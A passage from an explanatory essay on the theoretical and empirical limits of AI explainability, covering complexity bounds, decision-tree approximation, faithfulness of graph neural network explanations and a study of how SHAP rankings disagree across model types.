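The theorem doesn't limit faithfulness when the model belongs to G, because d(f, G) is then zero. For the noisy line, d(f, G) is only 0.01. The theorem also doesn't determine how many real applicants fall in the bad neighbourhood.

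*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its outputs. An explanation that is appreciably simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, because otherwise its short program would also compute the model. The two might differ on only one unimportant input, so it is more useful to ask how complex an explanation must be to reach a given accuracy.

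For a model with Lipschitz constant L and d features between 0 and 1, Rao divides the inputs into equal cells and stores the output at the centre of each. To keep the error within δ, the number of cells along each feature has to be at least

L√d / (2δ).

With L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the table needs 225 cells for two features and about 10¹⁵ for ten. It is always accurate enough, but a particular model may have a much shorter description.

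Rao also states a lower bound on the error for every Lipschitz model, but the bound is false. A constant function is Lipschitz for every positive constant L, and a very short program describes it without error. The proof treats L, which limits how much a function can vary, as the amount it does vary. Even without this mistake, the bound would be too weak to confirm that complexity grows exponentially with the number of features. For the ten features above, it would require only about 43 bits, ignoring constants.

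A counting argument confirms this for the hardest functions. Dividing each of the ten features into nine parts gives about 3.5 billion cells. A Lipschitz constant of 2 allows a function to have a bump slightly higher than 0.1 in each cell, pointing either up or down. Any two of these functions differ by more than 0.2 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2 to the power of about 3.5 billion such functions, so most of them need explanations of about 3.5 billion bits. Under the same limit on L, therefore, some models have simple explanations and others don't.

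*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) studies when a small decision tree can imitate a given classifier if each question in the tree must come from a fixed set. It proves that there are only three possibilities. The first is that trees cannot come arbitrarily close to the classifier. The second is that they can, but there is no general limit on the depth needed for a given accuracy. The third is that a single depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

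The loan model shows how the depth can be unlimited. Its boundary, 2 × income + savings = 12, is diagonal, while an ordinary tree splits on one feature at a time. Suppose 1,000 applicants lie along the boundary, alternately just above and just below it. Each leaf of the tree covers a stretch of neighbouring applicants and misclassifies about half of them. A tree with 100 leaves can classify at most 550 of the 1,000 correctly, and the maximum share approaches one half as the number of applicants grows. For applicants far from the boundary, a small tree may be perfectly accurate.

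### Perfect faithfulness without information

An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but useless, like the bank's explanation that the score is −2 because it is −2. A less obvious case occurs in graph neural networks, whose inputs are graphs, or sets of connected points, such as the atoms in a molecule. An explanation here is a part of the graph. It is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph doesn't change the prediction, and necessary if changing the part itself does. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero.

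*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that perfectly faithful explanations are completely uninformative for ordinary graph networks that are injective, meaning that they never give two different graphs the same internal representation. Changing any part of the graph that such a network uses alters its output at least slightly, so a perfectly sufficient explanation must include all of these parts. The receiver then learns nothing about which ones mattered most.

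The same thing happens without graphs. In the earlier model with five strong features and 995 weak ones, every feature affects the score, so the only perfectly sufficient list contains all 1,000. A receiver who already knows that the model uses every feature learns nothing from that list. They may learn something new from a list of the five strong features, but it is not perfectly faithful.

Short explanations can also lack necessity. For the student who would get an A for the project alone or for the quiz and exam together, {project} is sufficient, but changing the project mark does not change the grade. Its necessity and faithfulness are therefore both zero, although it correctly identifies one reason for the grade. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that some minimal explanations of graph networks have the same problem.

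According to Azzolin and colleagues, the negative result doesn't apply to modular networks, such as those that select part of the graph as the explanation and base the prediction on it. But *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* shows that many of these networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most faithfulness measures can miss this.

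### One decision, several models

Rebuilding a model can change its explanations even when the decision stays the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens. "Hypothesis class" here means the type of model the developer trains. The study trained four kinds of tree ensemble and one linear model (logistic regression) on each of 24 datasets. For test inputs that all five models gave the same label, it ranked the features by SHAP value and compared the rankings for every pair of models.

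Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 per cent had a rank correlation below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. A smaller experiment added neural networks.

| Models compared | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 10.0% |
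| Neural and neural | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 48.8% |

The study calls such pairs prediction-equivalent, which it defines as agreeing on every input in the dataset. But the models in the main comparison gave the same label on only 68.3 per cent of test inputs, on average. The 35.4 per cent therefore applies to models that happen to agree about one person, a much weaker condition.

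Some of the disagreement may come from the software rather than the type of model, because the study computed SHAP values with one program for the trees and another for the logistic regression. Repeated runs gave nearly the same values, which rules out sampling noise but not a systematic difference between the programs. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear correlations fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this drop to LIME's linear approximations, but the difference in SHAP programs could also have contributed.

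To rule out the effects of random training, a further experiment compared pairs of XGBoost tree-ensemble models that differed only in their random seed. Their explanations agreed perfectly. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models in each pair were probably identical. The neural networks are a better test of randomness, and more than a third of the comparisons between networks of the same type showed substantial disagreement.

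Thackshanaramana also claims to prove that if the true relationship contains an interaction between features, explanations will agree more within tree models than between trees and linear models, however much data the developer has. The proof does not support this. One step is that two trees that agree on the labels must eventually have the same SHAP values, but the argument for it uses nothing specific to trees. The same argument would apply to a tree and a linear model that agree on the labels, which would contradict the next step, that their SHAP values stay different.

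The step about trees is also false if SHAP explains scores, as it usually does. Suppose two trees approve only applicants who answer "yes" to both A and B, with a threshold of 0.5. Both trees give these applicants a score of 1. The first tree gives 0.4 to applicants who answer "yes" only to A, and the second gives 0.4 to those who answer "yes" only to B. Each tree gives everyone else 0. The trees make the same decision about everyone. But if the answers to A and B are independent, and "yes" is as common as "no" for each, an approved applicant's SHAP values are 0.425 for A and 0.225 for B in the first tree, and the reverse in the second. If SHAP explains the labels instead, any two models that agree on every possible input have identical SHAP values, whatever their type.

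The measurements do not depend on the theorem. In a dataset about people's incomes, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. A bank that wants simpler explanations can replace XGBoost with the logistic regression and truthfully explain its decisions using the new model. If it keeps XGBoost but explains its decisions using the logistic regression, it may tell an applicant that age mattered when another feature decided the case.
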